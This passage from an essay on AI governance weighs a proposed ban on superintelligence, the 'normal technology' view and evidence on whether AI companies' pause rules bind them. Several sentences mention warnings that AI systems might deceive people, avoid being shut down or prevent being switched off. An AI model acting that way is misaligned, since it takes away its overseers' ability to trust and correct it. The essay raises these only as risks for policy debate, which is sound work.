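Some people think the compromise relies too heavily on rules and that governments should forbid pursuing the goal itself until it is safe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, in the older sense of the word. The ban would end only once there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in".

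Tens of thousands of people signed within a few months. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of the leading AI companies had not signed when it appeared.

Scher and colleagues argue for such a ban in more detail. They note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and they argue that governments strictly regulate industries such as nuclear power for risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and even a sceptic's estimate of 0.1% would amount to eight million.

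They then argue that ordinary regulation can't reduce the risk, because regulators don't know how to align a superintelligence any better than companies do. If nobody knows how to make something safe, requiring developers to make it safe first is effectively a ban. This seems right, and it narrows the difference between the Statement and OpenAI's November proposal, since strictly requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards might stop the same projects. The main difference is that the Statement leaves the judgment to scientists in general and the public, while OpenAI's proposal would allow a much narrower group to make it.

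The two positions are also partly compatible. A researcher could sign the Statement and still hope that someone builds superintelligence in fifty years, just as governments can hope for a world without nuclear weapons under Article VI. A ban "for now" would arguably make the goal more purely symbolic than anything the companies have proposed.

However, a ban is still a rule, and people would have to keep following it as the goal came within reach. Its advantages are that it would apply to everyone and that governments could set the limit well short of the danger. Scher and colleagues would stop development before it produced AGI that could automate AI research, because they think superintelligence might quickly follow. They acknowledge that the world would lose some beneficial uses of AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose sensitive information, and investors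 would lose money.

Many researchers would resist, since most respondents to the AAAI survey opposed halting AGI research until full safety mechanisms existed. The Statement's conditions might also be impossible to meet if a few dissenting scientists could always prevent a "broad consensus". Supporters would probably reply that scientists do reach consensus on difficult questions, and that if they can't agree a machine is safe, nobody should build it.

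### Treating AI like other risky technologies

Others think both the symbol and the ban give AGI too much importance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend this view in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades because organisations are slow to adopt even very good new tools. They think people can therefore manage its risks as they manage those of other technologies, with audits, monitoring, liability and defences that still work when something fails. They oppose drastic steps to stop particular kinds of AI, partly because these would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build it.

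The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of about 80 people at the US Capitol in September 2025. Participants broadly agreed that the risks from AI emerge as systems get better at reasoning, acting alone and doing research, and don't depend on a single milestone called AGI. They favoured "no-regrets" steps that would be worth taking whenever AGI arrives. The federation suggested independent testing of models, military and emergency planning, and a government hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.

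These steps would help the compromise, because rules about particular abilities are easier to separate from the symbol than rules about AGI are. But few attendees seem to have thought ordinary measures would be enough, and several warned that systems might deceive people or avoid being shut down. The Future of Life Institute supported the meeting and also published the Statement, so someone can evidently want both routine precautions and a ban.

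The main weakness of ordinary risk management is that it relies on learning from accidents. Aviation became very safe because investigators examined crashes while other planes kept flying. This would not work if the first serious accident were irreversible. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that disasters rarely come without smaller failures first, and there were many of those in 2026. Companies found the problems, told many of the affected organisations and repaired their systems, roughly as ordinary risk management requires. But people could switch these systems off, so the experience is much less reassuring about systems that might be able to prevent that.

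### Signs that the goal is more than a symbol

OpenAI is treating advanced AI as something to build, rather than as a symbol. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* quotes the company's belief that by March 2028 AI systems working with its staff may do a significant fraction of its research. OpenAI presents this as an alternative to full automation, and a forecast is not quite a plan. But people rarely set dates for symbols, and OpenAI has to decide how many chips and researchers it will need by then.

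Outsiders can also look at who makes the rules and what happens when they become expensive.

| What to look for | If AGI is only a symbol | Evidence up to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for stopping work | A rule that the company published in advance | OpenAI paused after incidents, and Anthropic delayed training under standards it had just raised |
| Who can stop it | People with no stake in the project | Two of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors are not also on the company's board |
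| Conditions for restarting | Outsiders confirm that the company has fixed the problem | OpenAI restarted by its own decision |
| Changes to the rules | No looser as models improve | Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause in February and raised its training standards in November |
| What happens before release | The rules cover training and internal use | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after building it |

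No single row is conclusive, because a company might loosen a rule that was badly written, or restart quickly because it had solved the problem. It would be more telling if a company tightened its written rules but they never stopped it from doing something it wanted to do.

Anthropic plans to begin its next training run in January 2027, after a delay whose minimum length it announced in advance. If it hasn't met its new standards by then and waits until it has, while its rivals carry on, that would be better evidence that its rules determine what it builds than the first six weeks were.
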